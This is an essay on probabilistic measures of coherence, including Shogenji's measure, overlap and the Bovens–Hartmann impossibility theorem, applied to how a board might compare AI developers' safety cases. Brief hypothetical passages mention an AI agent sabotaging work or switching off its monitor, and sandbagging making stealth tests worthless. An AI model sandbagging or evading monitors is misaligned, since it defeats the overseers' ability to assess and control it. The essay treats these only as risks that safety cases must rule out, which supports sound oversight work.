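Michael Schippers, one of Koscholke's co-authors, had already proved in 2014 that Agreement conflicts with an even weaker principle, which requires only that all independent sets get the same score. For example, one pair of independent claims might have a probability of 0.9 each, and another pair 0.5 each. The weaker principle requires both pairs to get the same score, but Agreement requires a higher score for the first pair, because each conditional probability is 0.9 instead of 0.5.

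Glass, in *Problems with Priors in Probabilistic Measures of Coherence*, links the split to how the measures treat prior probabilities. For two claims, he showed that the overlap formula is equivalent to this one:

Overlap(A, B) = 1 / [1/P(A given B) + 1/P(B given A) − 1]

The overlap depends only on the probability of A given B and the probability of B given A. If both go up, the overlap must go up too, whatever the claims' starting probabilities were. Shogenji's score also depends on those starting probabilities.

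Hartmann and Trpin point out that Schippers's proof covers only pairs, so the two principles might still be compatible for sets of three or more claims. They leave this question for further study. However, their definitions seem to imply that the principles conflict for larger sets too, although their paper does not make this argument. In a set of three independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each, the probability of one claim given either or both of the others is 0.9, and the probability of two claims given the third is 0.81. In a set of three independent claims with a probability of 0.5 each, these values are 0.5 and 0.25. Agreement therefore requires a higher score for the first set, while Dependence puts both sets at the threshold. The same construction works for any number of claims.

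For an actual safety case, it may matter more that the principles so rarely apply. Hartmann and Trpin generated 10,000 random probability distributions for each size of set and counted how many met one of the conditions in Dependence:

| Claims in the set | Groups of two or more claims | Distributions to which Dependence applies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 11 | 227 |
| 5 | 26 | 9 |
| 6 | 57 | 0 |

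The count falls sharply because every group of claims must depart from independence in the same direction or not at all, and the number of groups roughly doubles with each new claim. Random distributions probably exaggerate the problem, since people writing a safety case choose claims that are meant to support one another. Still, an otherwise well-connected set doesn't count as coherent under Dependence if even one pair of its claims is in tension, and a long safety case is likely to contain at least one such pair.

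Hartmann and Trpin expect Agreement to apply even less often, because it requires every conditional probability to move in the same direction between two distributions. It can fail to apply even to a pair of claims. If the two swap their separate probabilities while their joint probability stays the same, one conditional probability rises and the other falls.

They think Agreement is wrong and Dependence is right for pairs but too strict for large sets. Besides the party example, they object that Agreement has little to do with the inferential, evidential and explanatory links that BonJour had in mind. This second argument is weaker, at least for explanation, because their own measure cannot detect explanation either.

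If Hartmann and Trpin's example counts against Dependence, it also counts against their own measure. In a town where it rains half the time, 20% of people read a book and 90% wear a raincoat when it rains, compared with 10% and 30% when it is dry. Given the weather, reading and wearing a raincoat are independent. "It is raining", "this person is reading" and "this person is wearing a raincoat" are positively correlated, so Dependence requires a score above the threshold. Hartmann and Trpin find this doubtful, because most people aren't reading, whatever the weather. The three claims have an overlap of only about 0.13, which rises to about 0.37 if "reading" is replaced with "not reading". Yet their measure gives the set with "reading" the higher score, about 2.42 compared with about 1.42 for the set with "not reading".

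### Appeals to intuition

Where principles give no answer, philosophers often use test cases such as Tweety, in which most people supposedly agree about which set is more coherent. Koscholke and colleagues report that overlap matches the expected verdict in every standard two-claim test except one, which Ken Akiba proposed in 2000. In Akiba's case, someone rolls a fair die. One pair of claims is "it will land on 2" and "it will land on 2 or 4", and the other is "it will land on 2" and "it will land on 2, 4 or 6". Akiba thought the two pairs equally coherent, because "it will land on 2" entails the other claim in both. Shogenji and Olsson replied that the claims in the first pair agree more closely about the result. That pair has an overlap of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for the second, and a Shogenji score of 3, compared with 2.

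Koscholke and colleagues agree with Shogenji and Olsson and conclude that overlap passes this test too. They may be right about the die, but a test case is weak evidence when people disagree about the correct answer. They also concede that the test cases are somewhat biased, since several rest on the intuition that overlap matters. In Schupbach's robbery case, for example, there are eight equally likely suspects, and three witnesses each name three of them. In the first version, any two witnesses have two suspects in common, and in the second, any two have only one. All three witnesses agree on just one suspect in both versions. The overlap is 0.25 in the first version and 0.14 in the second, while the Shogenji score is 2.37 in both. The example counts against Shogenji's measure only for someone who already thinks that the extra shared suspects add to coherence.

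The psychologists Harris and Hahn (2009), in *Bayesian rationality in evaluating multiple testimonies*, compared people's judgements about witness testimony with a version of Bayes' theorem that makes the effect of coherence explicit. They used a modified version of a murder case devised by Bovens and Hartmann. Participants took account of how well the testimonies fitted together, as well as prior beliefs and the reliability of the witnesses. This suggests that people use coherence when they decide what to believe, and in roughly the right direction, but the study did not compare the rival measures.

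A later study by Koscholke and Jekel did make that comparison. In a laboratory in Göttingen, 57 participants worked through ten of the philosophers' test cases in random order. In most of them, participants said which of two sets of claims fitted together better, or whether both fitted equally well, and then rated each set on a slider from −100 to 100. Guessing among the three answers would have matched 33% of choices, and the measures matched between 31% and 60%. Overlap, Meijs's averaged version of it and Roche's measure did best, at 59% to 60%. Roche's was clearly the best predictor of the slider ratings, with a correlation of 0.84 between its scores and the average ratings.

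Even the best measures failed to predict about two choices in five. In one test case, participants ranked five pairs of claims, and only six people gave the exact order that 44% of the measures implied. About a third of the participants gave an order that did not fit any measure, even when the researchers allowed a couple of swaps.

The results support the two measures in the party table that are higher when B avoids A. This casts some doubt on Hartmann and Trpin's view that the opposite verdict is obvious, though the party was not among the ten cases tested, and participants might have agreed with them about it. The results also depend on the choice of cases, which came from a collection that Koscholke and colleagues later called somewhat biased towards overlap.

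A larger and better balanced study would still not settle which measure a safety board should use. It would show how people judge coherence, and Hartmann and Trpin note that it is controversial to infer from this how anyone ought to judge it. People make systematic mistakes about probability, so a measure that predicted their judgements perfectly would reproduce those mistakes. Intuitions are also least dependable for large arguments, where a board would most need help. Test cases mostly involve two or three claims because few people have a clear sense of how well forty claims fit together.

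Research on juries raises the same problem. *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* (Schubert and Olsson, 2013) describes studies in which jurors arrange the evidence into stories and choose the story that covers the most evidence most coherently. In other experiments, people found witnesses more credible when their testimony was consistent, although consistency within one witness's testimony mattered more than consistency between witnesses. Schubert and Olsson accept that jurors rely heavily on coherence and ask whether they are justified in doing so, which the experiments cannot show.

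### Two concepts, or two purposes

Olsson argues that overlap measures how far claims agree, while Shogenji's measure is more plausible as a measure of how striking their agreement is. Two witnesses who both name Steve therefore score higher than two who both say "Steve, Martin or David" on Shogenji's measure, but not on overlap.

The distinction explains part of the party example. When A and B are both unlikely to attend, but each tends to come if the other does, two reports that they both came make a striking combination. When both are likely to come anyway, the reports agree more often than not about who was there, but the agreement isn't striking. The distinction doesn't account for the tension between the reports when B avoids A. A defender of overlap has to accept that claims can agree fairly strongly even though each makes the other less likely.

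Schippers (2014), in *Coherence, striking agreement, and reliability*, argues that only agreement is a genuine concept of coherence. He thinks that a story's specificity should be kept separate from its coherence when assessing whether the witnesses are reliable. That separation would suit a safety board, which would not want to favor claims merely because they are bold.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Olsson's 2022 defence of overlap presents it as an explication in Carnap's sense. An explication is a precise replacement for a vague concept, and it can be useful even where it departs from ordinary usage. On this view, a single counterintuitive verdict, such as the one about the party, need not rule the measure out. Olsson also objects to measures that average over groups of claims, partly because they require so much calculation. Hartmann and Trpin make the same complaint about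 Koscholke and colleagues' version of overlap, which takes 28,501 comparisons for ten claims and more than 1.7 billion for twenty.

Koscholke and colleagues are pluralists. They conclude from the conflict between Agreement and Dependence that there is no one true measure of coherence, and that philosophers should look for the best measure satisfying each principle. They would compare a measure that satisfies Agreement only with others that do. When they wrote, they found no argument in the literature for preferring one principle to the other. Hartmann and Trpin's party example is such an argument, and how persuasive it is depends on how obvious one finds their verdict.

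Pluralism is a reasonable response to "coherence" having two meanings, but it would leave the board with two opposite rankings of the monitoring cases. Someone would have to decide which kind of coherence the board cared about before the cases arrived. Otherwise the start-up could report its Shogenji score, the established developer could report its overlap, and both could correctly claim to have the more coherent argument.

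Hartmann and Trpin would choose a measure by how well it distinguishes sets of true claims from sets that contain a false one. Bovens and Hartmann argued similarly in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), where they complained that existing accounts tried to make the intuitive notion of coherence precise without considering the role it was supposed to play.

The measures have already been used for one practical task with a clear aim. Computer scientists who analyse large collections of text often represent a topic as a set of keywords, and they want to know whether those keywords make sense together to a reader. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Röder and colleagues tested several of the philosophers' measures for this purpose in 2015, including overlap, Shogenji's and Fitelson's, then built a new one whose scores correlated better with readers' ratings. Human judgement was the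 right standard because the aim was to find topics that people would recognise as coherent. A safety board has a different aim, and readers' judgement is not enough for it, because a false claim can seem to fit perfectly well.

Hartmann and Trpin tested four overlap measures on simulated sets of claims. Their own measure did best on average, though Koscholke and colleagues' came close. They did not test Shogenji's measure, Fitelson's or the difference measure, so their results don't show whether the board should have used an overlap measure or Shogenji's to compare the two monitoring cases.

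What coherence is used for also matters. Schubert and Olsson want it to indicate whether witnesses are reliable, and they prove that a higher Shogenji score does so in the special case where either all the witnesses are reliable or none is. Trpin and Justin simulated agents who instead treated a drop in coherence as a warning that something had gone wrong with their evidence. This made the agents' beliefs more accurate when the evidence was noisy, but tended to mislead them when it was systematically biased.

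## Can every pair of arguments be ranked by coherence?

A coherence measure gives each set of claims a number, so it can rank any two safety cases, though another measure might reverse the order. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) proves that no ranking of all sets of claims, whatever formula produces it, can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets is also the more probable given the evidence.

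### From reports to a probability

Their proof uses a simple model of evidence in which a separate source reports that each of n claims is true. The sources are equally reliable. Each gives its report with probability p if its claim is true and with a lower probability q if its claim is false, so they all have the same likelihood ratio, x = q/p. They are also independent, meaning that a source's report depends only on whether its own claim is true. Safety tests that share a flaw would violate this assumption.

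Let a₀ be the probability, before any reports, that none of the claims is false. Let a₁ be the probability that exactly one is false, and so on up to aₙ. These numbers add up to 1, and a₀ is the joint probability. If exactly i claims are false, then n − i sources report correctly, each with probability p, and i sources report wrongly, each with probability q. The probability of receiving all n reports is then pⁿ⁻ⁱqⁱ, which equals pⁿxⁱ. Bayes' theorem divides the probability that all the claims are true and all the reports arrive, a₀pⁿ, by the total probability that all the reports arrive. The factor pⁿ cancels, which leaves:

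P(all true given the reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

For the two claims about Gemini, a₀ is 0.65, a₁ is 0.20 and a₂ is 0.15. If each claim has a test with x = 1/3, the probability that both are true rises from 0.65 to 0.89. DeepMind's second branch needs only one of the claims to be true, and the probability of that rises from 0.85 to 0.98. The philosopher John Earman had already used this kind of model to calculate the probability that at least one of several independent reports of a miracle is true.

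### Two arguments that change places

Suppose a board has two safety cases, S and T. Each rests on three claims that must all be true, for instance that a monitor flags sabotage, that staff investigate every alarm and that the AI agent cannot switch the monitor off. The probabilities are invented:

| Safety case | None false (a₀) | One false (a₁) | Two false (a₂) | All false (a₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
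| S | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| T | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Both cases start with a 20% chance that all three claims are true. With fairly reliable tests (x = 0.2), that chance rises to 0.82 for S and 0.77 for T. With weak tests (x = 0.8), it rises to only 0.280 for S and 0.283 for T. The denominator for T minus the denominator for S is 0.25x(1 − x)(0.6 − x), so S has the higher probability when x is below 0.6 and T has the higher probability when x is above it. At x = 0.6, both probabilities are about 0.40.

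The ranking flips because different errors matter at different levels of reliability. When sources are reliable, one mistaken report is unusual and two together are very rare, so the main danger is that exactly one claim is false. S does better here because it has the lower a₁. When sources are weak, mistaken reports are common, and it helps if an argument that fails tends to have several false claims, because each extra one requires another mistaken report. T then does slightly better, since its expected number of false claims is 1.7, compared with 1.6 for S.

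### The theorem

Bovens and Hartmann show that four assumptions cannot all be true:

- Coherence applies to sets of claims of any size.
- The coherence of a set depends only on the probabilities of its claims and their combinations.
- Coherence puts all sets in order. Of any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other, and the ranking is transitive.
- If one set is at least as coherent as another, it is at least as probable after the reports, other things being equal.

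The "other things" in the last assumption are the reliability of the sources and the joint probability, a₀.

S and T are enough to prove that the assumptions conflict. By the third assumption, S is at least as coherent as T or T is at least as coherent as S. If S is at least as coherent, the fourth assumption requires it to be at least as probable as T at every reliability, but it is less probable at x = 0.8. If T is at least as coherent, it must be at least as probable as S at every reliability, but it is less probable at x = 0.2. The coherence ranking cannot switch at x = 0.6 to avoid this problem, because under the second assumption coherence depends on the claims and not on their sources.

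The proof does not use a formula for coherence, so it also applies to measures that nobody has invented yet. Bovens and Hartmann compare the result to Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual preferences into a social ranking satisfies four reasonable conditions.

They also show how to produce more examples. In an argument with ten claims, suppose the probability that exactly five are false is 0.3. Moving 0.03 of that probability to exactly four false claims and 0.06 to exactly six gives a new argument with the same a₀, and the order of the two arguments reverses at x = 0.5. Nearly every long argument can therefore be paired with others that no coherence ranking can safely place above or below it.

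If two arguments each have three claims and the same a₀, and every division of the remaining probability among a₁, a₂ and a₃ is equally likely, they change places in the ranking in exactly one case in six. Real safety cases are not random draws, but this rate suggests that pairs like S and T are not unusual.

Holding a₀ fixed makes the theorem harder to prove. Without that condition, sets of two claims are enough to prove it. Bovens and Hartmann compare a pair of claims with probabilities (a₀, a₁, a₂) of (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) to a pair with (0.10, 0.10, 0.80). The posterior probability that both claims are true is lower for the first pair at x = 0.1 (0.74 versus 0.85) but higher at x = 0.5 (0.35 versus 0.29).

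Once a₀ is the same, pairs can no longer flip. With two claims, a₂ equals 1 − a₀ − a₁, so the formula becomes:

P(both true given the reports) = a₀ / [a₀ + (1 − a₀)x² + a₁(x − x²)]

Two pairs with the same a₀ and the same x differ only in a₁. Since x − x² is positive when x is between 0 and 1, the pair with the lower a₁ is more probable at every reliability. The overlap measure, which is a₀/(a₀ + a₁) for pairs, always ranks such pairs correctly.

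Bovens and Hartmann say that every existing measure does the same, but Shogenji's does not. Suppose the claims in one pair have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the claims in another each have a probability of 0.45, and both pairs have a joint probability of 0.2. Shogenji's measure gives 1.25 to the first pair and 0.99 to the second. Yet the probability that exactly one claim is true, a₁, is 0.6 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so the second pair is more probable after the tests, whatever their quality.

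### Which assumption should go?

An assessor can avoid the contradiction by dropping the first assumption and asking only how well each claim, on its own, fits what they already believe. Bovens and Hartmann are reluctant to do this, because people often believe several reports together when they would have doubted each one alone.

They think the third assumption is the weakest. When claims support each other in some respects and conflict in others, they see no reason why one set must be at least as coherent as the other. They are less willing to give up the fourth. They concede that factors sometimes interact, and cite Kant's view that intelligence makes a person with a good will better and a person without one worse. But they think such an interaction needs a special explanation, and they cannot see what would explain one between coherence and reliability.

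S and T suggest that giving up the fourth assumption is more reasonable than Bovens and Hartmann allow. The quality of the sources determines whether single errors or multiple errors are the greater danger, and a set of claims can be well protected against one but not the other. Whichever assumption is dropped, a board cannot rely on one score to pick the more probable argument at every level of reliability.

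In *Why There Cannot Be a Single Probabilistic Measure of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann (2005) conclude that coherence is a vector, meaning a list of properties with a value for each. They call the components weakly but not strongly separable. Weak separability means that improving one component while everything else stays the same always raises the probability of the claims. Strong separability also requires the trade-offs among the components to stay the same when something outside the list, such as reliability, changes. A single number could replace the list only if the components were strongly separable.

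Sets of three claims with the same a₀ differ in two relevant ways, which are the probability a₁ that exactly one claim is false and the expected number of false claims. Lowering a₁ or raising the expected number, with the other fixed, makes it more probable that all three claims are true at every x between 0 and 1. The relative importance of the two depends on x. An increase of 0.1 in the expected number of false claims offsets an increase in a₁ of 0.1x/(1 − x), which is 0.025 at x = 0.2 and 0.4 at x = 0.8. Compared with S, T has an expected number of false claims that is 0.1 higher and an a₁ that is 0.15 higher. The three claims in T are therefore less likely than those in S to all be true at x = 0.2, and more likely at x = 0.8.

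A vector could still be turned into a score by weighting its components. *A graded Bayesian coherence notion* does this for a vector based on the first four of BonJour's criteria, with weights that depend on the context. But the weights would have to depend on the reliability of the tests to rank S and T correctly, so improving a test would change how coherent the same claims are.

### A partial ordering

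Bovens and Hartmann instead rank sets of claims only where reliability makes no difference to the order. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, they first consider measuring coherence by how much the reports multiply the probability that all the claims are true. This would underrate the coherence of claims that were already probable. Reports might double the probability of a set of unrelated and improbable claims, but they can raise the probability of equivalent claims from 0.9 to at most 1, a gain of one ninth, even though equivalent claims agree perfectly.

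They therefore divide the probability after the reports by the highest value it could have with the same a₀, the same number of claims and the same x. That maximum occurs when the claims are equivalent, so that they are either all true or all false. The result is:

c(x) = [a₀ + (1 − a₀)xⁿ] / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

One set is at least as coherent as another if its c(x) is at least as high for every x between 0 and 1. If each set has the higher c(x) for some values of x, neither ranks above the other. For example, S and T are unranked because c(x) is 0.84 for S and 0.79 for T at x = 0.2, but 0.85 for S and 0.86 for T at x = 0.8. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2004) shows that this ranking keeps the connection between coherence and belief. If two sets have the same size and the same a₀, the higher-ranked set is at least as probable at every reliability.

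The ordering ranks some familiar cases as expected. It ranks the three claims about Tweety as more coherent than the two that leave out the penguin, which plain overlap cannot do. BonJour posed another test by contrasting "all ravens are black", "this bird is a raven" and "this bird is black" with three unrelated claims about a chair, electrons and the day of the week. When Bovens and Hartmann give each set plausible probabilities, the ordering ranks the raven claims as more coherent.

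The test is simpler for pairs, where one ranks at least as high as another only if both its a₁ and its ratio of a₁ to a₀ are no higher. Of the two monitoring cases on which Shogenji's measure and overlap disagree, neither passes this test against the other. The established developer has a higher a₁ than the start-up (0.45 against 0.14) but a lower ratio (0.83 against 2.8). The developer's c(x) is higher when x is below about 0.38, and the start-up's is higher above that.

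The ordering still depends on how an author divides the content into claims. If few men are unmarried and few unmarried people are men, "the culprit is a man" and "the culprit is unmarried" fit together badly, but the single claim "the culprit is a bachelor" has no such conflict. Bovens and Hartmann accept this dependence and point out that every existing measure has it. The dependence is more worrying for safety cases, because a team could hide a conflict between two claims by merging them into one. A fair comparison would need a rule for dividing arguments into claims.

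### Clear cases that the ordering leaves out

Meijs and Douven (2005), in *Bovens and Hartmann on coherence*, objected that the ordering sometimes fails to rank two sets even when one is obviously more coherent. In their example, the body of a Tokyo murder victim is equally likely to be in any of 100 squares on a map, and two witnesses each name an area. In one situation, the areas share one square, and 38 other squares are in only one of the two areas. In another, the areas share 26 squares, and 48 others are in only one.

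The reports in the second situation seem to fit together better. Their overlap is 0.35, compared with 0.03 in the first. If the two witnesses in each situation name equally large areas, the Shogenji score is 1.04 in the second situation and 0.25 in the first. But a₁ is also higher in the second situation, at 0.48 compared with 0.38, so Bovens and Hartmann's ordering does not rank the two pairs of reports.

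Bovens and Hartmann (2005), in *Coherence and the Role of Specificity*, agree that the second set of reports is intuitively more coherent. They attribute the lack of a ranking to the specificity of the reports, which they consider alongside overlap and mutual support. Suppose two witnesses name ten squares each and have one in common, while two others name 80 each and have 64 in common. The second pair's reports overlap far more, but this is expected because they are so vague. Bovens and Hartmann would hesitate to say which pair's reports are more coherent. They think the reports in the first situation of Meijs and Douven's example are slightly more specific, and that this is enough to prevent a ranking.

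They compare this to a standard test of economic inequality, which counts one income distribution as more equal than another only if the poorest 10%, the poorest 20% and so on all have at least as large a share of total income as in the other. Incomes of 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 seem clearly more equal than 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 12. But the two richest people in the second group have the same income, which is enough to prevent the test from ranking the distributions.

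The comparison makes the gaps in the ordering easier to understand, but it does not show that a safety board should accept them. A board has no reason to reward specificity, and in Meijs and Douven's example the reports in the second situation are also more likely to be true together at every level of reliability. A board that refused to choose between the two situations would be ignoring useful information.

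Meijs and Douven also used sets of claims that cannot all be true. In reply, Bovens and Hartmann restricted their ordering to consistent sets, so it does not rank a safety case with a hidden contradiction.

### Can the complete ranking be saved?

Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, argue that the theorem applies to a stronger claim than supporters of coherence need to make. It assumes that equally coherent sets must be equally probable after the reports, other things being equal. A supporter could claim only that a more coherent set is more probable, and treat sets whose order reverses, such as S and T, as equally coherent.

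This avoids the contradiction but forces further ties. Let U be a third safety case with probabilities of 0.20, 0.12, 0.60 and 0.08 for none, one, two and three false claims. The order of U and T reverses at x = 0.48, so they must tie. T already ties with S, and because the ranking is transitive, it must treat S and U as equally coherent, even though S is more probable than U at every level of test reliability. The partial ordering ranks S above U and leaves only their comparisons with T open.

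Meijs and Douven also question whether to hold a₀ fixed. They suggest fixing the separate probability of each claim instead, so that a rise in the joint probability can count as a rise in coherence. This works for pairs, since raising the joint probability then raises every measure and makes the two claims more probable after the reports. For larger sets, they knew of no example that would restore the theorem, but they could not prove that none exists.

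One does exist. Let V and W be sets of three claims, each of which has a probability of 0.5:

| Set | None false | One false | Two false | All false | All true after reports, x = 0.2 | All true after reports, x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| W | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.34 |

If the claims within each set are interchangeable, so that each is as likely as the others to be the only false one or the only true one, then V scores higher than W on Shogenji's measure, overlap, mean difference support, Fitelson's measure, Roche's measure and the Hartmann–Trpin measure. But W is more probable than V when the tests are reliable. In W, the truth of any two claims guarantees the third, so good evidence for two of them is also good evidence for the whole argument.

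In 2008, Jonah Schupbach similarly objected that fixing a₀ makes little sense for someone who accepts Shogenji's measure, because a₀ is its numerator. Shogenji had proposed fixing the denominator instead, which is the product of the claims' separate probabilities. If both are fixed, all the remaining sets have the same score. Schupbach showed that the conflict disappears if the denominator is fixed instead of a₀, along with the reliability of the sources and the probability of receiving all the reports. A higher Shogenji score then always means a higher probability that all the claims are true.

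Schupbach claimed only that Bovens and Hartmann needed to defend their conditions, not that his alternatives were right. That seems fair, but his alternatives preserve the guarantee in very few cases. The probability of receiving all the reports is pⁿ times the denominator of Bovens and Hartmann's formula. For two sets of the same size with different probabilities a₀ to aₙ, those denominators are equal at only a few values of x, if any. A guarantee that held at x = 0.3 could fail if someone improved the tests slightly.

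Meijs and Douven also suggest defining reliability differently, for instance as the probability that a source reports a true claim. They report that Meijs found a definition that prevents flips between sets with the same a₀. But a new definition would not change the probabilities of S and T at x = 0.2 and x = 0.8, and an assessor would still need x to calculate them.

Meijs and Douven's most radical suggestion is to work backwards from coherence to probability. People often find it easier to judge whether several claims fit together than to estimate their joint probability, so their judgements of coherence might help to set the probabilities. Meijs and Douven leave open the empirical question of whether this makes the probabilities more accurate.

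### Ranking only where the measures agree

Another way to get a partial ordering is to choose a panel of measures in advance and rank one set above another only if every measure on the panel does. The resulting ordering is transitive because each measure's ranking is. Any panel that included both Shogenji's measure and the overlap measure would leave the monitoring cases of the start-up and the established developer unranked.

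Agreement among the measures, though, does not guarantee a more probable argument. If the claims within S and within T are interchangeable, the scores are:

| Measure | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Shogenji | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| Overlap | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Mean difference support | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Fitelson | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Roche | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Hartmann–Trpin | 1.85 | 3.09 |

All six measures rank T above S, but S is more probable whenever x is below 0.6. A board that relied on these measures would therefore choose the less probable argument when the tests are good.

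Meijs and Douven give an example that causes even more trouble for a panel. It has two sets of three claims, each claim with a probability of about 0.1. In the first set, the second and third claims are nearly always true together, but the first claim is hardly ever true when they are. In the second set, the claims are almost independent. Five measures, including mean difference support, Fitelson's measure and Meijs's averaged overlap, rank the first set higher because the near-duplicate claims raise its average. But the first set's joint probability is 0.0004, compared with 0.001 for the second.

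Given the reports, the claims in the first set are less likely to all be true than those in the second at every level of reliability. At x = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.15. Bovens and Hartmann's ordering ranks the second set higher, whereas a panel of those five measures would rank the first set higher. Adding Shogenji's measure or plain overlap to the panel would leave the sets unranked, since both favour the second. The choice of panel therefore matters almost as much as the choice of a single measure. Adding measures to a panel can leave more pairs unranked, but never fewer.

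If a board wants to know which argument to believe, Bovens and Hartmann's ordering is better than a panel, because it takes account of how evidence affects the claims. A panel may still help show that a verdict does not depend on one philosopher's formula.

### What an assessor can do with an unranked pair

The first step is to find out why the pair is unranked. Bovens and Hartmann distinguish two kinds of indeterminacy. In the first, assessors disagree about the probabilities, as detectives might disagree about how strongly a kitchen knife and a butler's jacket point to the butler. Better evidence about the claims may settle that disagreement. In the second, assessors accept the same probabilities, but the ranking of the sets reverses as reliability varies, and more discussion of how well the claims fit together will not resolve it.

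To rank S and T, the assessor only needs to know whether x is above or below 0.6. This is easier to establish than an exact likelihood ratio, which the external reviewers of DeepMind's case declined to give. For example, if the assessor can rule out sandbagging, x might be low enough to favour S.

The board does not always need a coherence ranking. The established developer's two monitoring claims are more likely to be true together than the start-up's at every level of reliability. At x = 0.2, the probabilities are 0.86 for the established developer and 0.45 for the start-up. Anyone with the probabilities needed to calculate c(x) can compare these figures directly.

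Even if the assessor knows nothing about x, one of the two possible mistakes may be worse than the other. S leads T by as much as five percentage points when the tests are reliable, while T never leads S by more than about a third of a percentage point. If the board has to choose one and the consequences of error are otherwise the same, it has good reason to choose S.

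## Does higher coherence make the claims more probable?

Bovens and Hartmann's theorem came out of an older argument about whether coherence leads to truth. In their 1994 paper *What Price Coherence?*, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that a set of beliefs can become more coherent and less likely to be true at the same time.

In their example, a detective believes that a Mr Dunnit had a motive for a murder and that several credible witnesses say they saw him do it. Another credible witness says she saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom this witness mistook for him. Adding the twin makes the detective's beliefs fit together much better. But adding a claim to a set never raises the set's joint probability, and lowers it unless the other claims already made the new one certain.

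The same thing happens in the Tweety example if one in ten ground-dwelling birds is an ostrich and the rest are penguins. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" then raises the Shogenji score from 0.04 to 4 but lowers the joint probability of the claims from 0.010 to 0.009.

Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepted Klein and Warfield's proof about sets of beliefs but thought the relevant question was whether coherence makes each particular belief more likely to be true. On his view, a belief does not become less probable just because it is included in a larger set.

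Cross (1999), in *Coherence and truth conducive justification*, argued that the proof does not apply to BonJour's theory, which was Klein and Warfield's main target. BonJour's claim concerned beliefs that an actual person has held in a system that stayed coherent and stable over time. The system must also contain laws attributing high reliability to many of the beliefs the person formed without inference. Olsson suspects that this last requirement alone makes the beliefs likely to be true, in which case the theory has little to do with coherence.

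### The probability given the reports

Bovens and Olsson (2002), in *Believing more, risking less*, found a more basic fault, which is that Klein and Warfield compared the probabilities the claims had before any evidence came in, even though the detective has evidence for each one. They should have compared the probability of the smaller set given the evidence for its claims with the probability of the larger set given the evidence for its claims.

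Olsson calls a measure propositionally truth-conducive if a more coherent set always has a higher joint probability. He calls it doxastically truth-conducive if a more coherent set always has a higher joint probability given that someone believes the claims. He treats a belief as one kind of report, so the second definition also covers witnesses and test results. Philosophers now usually mean the second definition when they call a measure truth-conducive.

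Olsson (2018), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, retells Bovens and Olsson's example. One witness reports that a robbery suspect drove away from the scene at high speed, and another that he owns the right type of gun. A third reports that he banked a large sum the next day. If the witnesses are independent and reliable enough, the three claims together can be more probable after all three reports than the first two claims together were after the first two reports.

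The effect can be large, as in the Tweety example. If each source has a likelihood ratio of x = 0.1, the probability that Tweety is a ground-dwelling bird is 0.09 after two reports, and the probability that Tweety is a ground-dwelling bird and a penguin is 0.48 after three. The larger set of claims is more probable as long as x is below about 0.90.

This depends on the third report. If nobody reports that Tweety is a penguin and someone adds the claim only as a likely explanation, the joint probability falls from 0.093 to 0.083. Klein and Warfield are therefore right about claims without their own evidence. A developer might explain a model's ignorance of a pathogen by claiming that unlearning worked. If the developer also tests the unlearning, the whole argument may become more probable. Without a test, adding the explanation makes the argument less probable, even if its coherence score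 rises just as much.

It also matters whose probabilities these are. Someone who fully believes a claim may give it a probability of 1, which coherence cannot raise. Olsson avoids this problem by using objective probabilities, but he notes that one person can also apply their own probabilities to another person's beliefs. A safety board would do this when it reads a developer's case.

Even when probabilities are calculated given the reports, a higher score on some measures doesn't always make the claims more probable. Olsson points out that two claims that are certain to be true have a Shogenji score of only 1, while two bold claims that agree can score far higher and still be doubtful. A fair test also has to hold the reliability of the sources fixed. Otherwise, a less coherent story could be more probable just because its witnesses were more reliable.

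### Can agreement make worthless reports credible?

C. I. Lewis thought that if fairly unreliable witnesses independently told the same story, their agreement could establish it almost beyond doubt. False witnesses have a huge number of stories to choose from, so several of them are very unlikely to choose the same one by chance. But Lewis insisted that each report must have some credibility of its own. BonJour used the same example in 1985 to argue that the reports need none. If the witnesses are independent, he wrote, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation.

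The disagreement matters to coherentists because BonJour wanted coherence to be the source of justification. If each belief needs a little support of its own before coherence can help justify it, the theory becomes a weak form of foundationalism, the view that some beliefs have support that doesn't come from other beliefs.

Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that BonJour was wrong if the dispute is put in terms of probability, and Olsson extended the proof in 2002 to witnesses who say different things. The version for two reports of the same claim, A, is short:

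1. A report is worthless on its own if it is as likely when A is false as when A is true, so x = 1.
2. The reports are independent if, once it is settled whether A is true, one report says nothing about whether the other will arrive. The probability of getting both is then the product of their separate probabilities, both when A is true and when A is false.
3. The likelihood ratio for the two reports together is therefore 1 × 1 = 1, and by Bayes' theorem the probability of A stays where it was.

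A thousand such reports would do no better, so there is no point in repeating a stealth test that sandbagging has made worthless. Lewis was right that agreement among independent reports can make a claim probable, but only if each report is at least slightly better than worthless. With x = 0.9, a single report raises a probability of 0.1 to only 0.11, but 42 independent reports raise it to 0.90.

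Coherence also has no effect at the other extreme, where every report guarantees that its claim is true. Olsson notes that the claims are then certain, however well or badly they fit together.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proof that vindicated Lewis used a stronger definition of independence than his own. Under his weaker definition, reports that are worthless individually can jointly support a claim. BonJour gradually moved away from coherentism.

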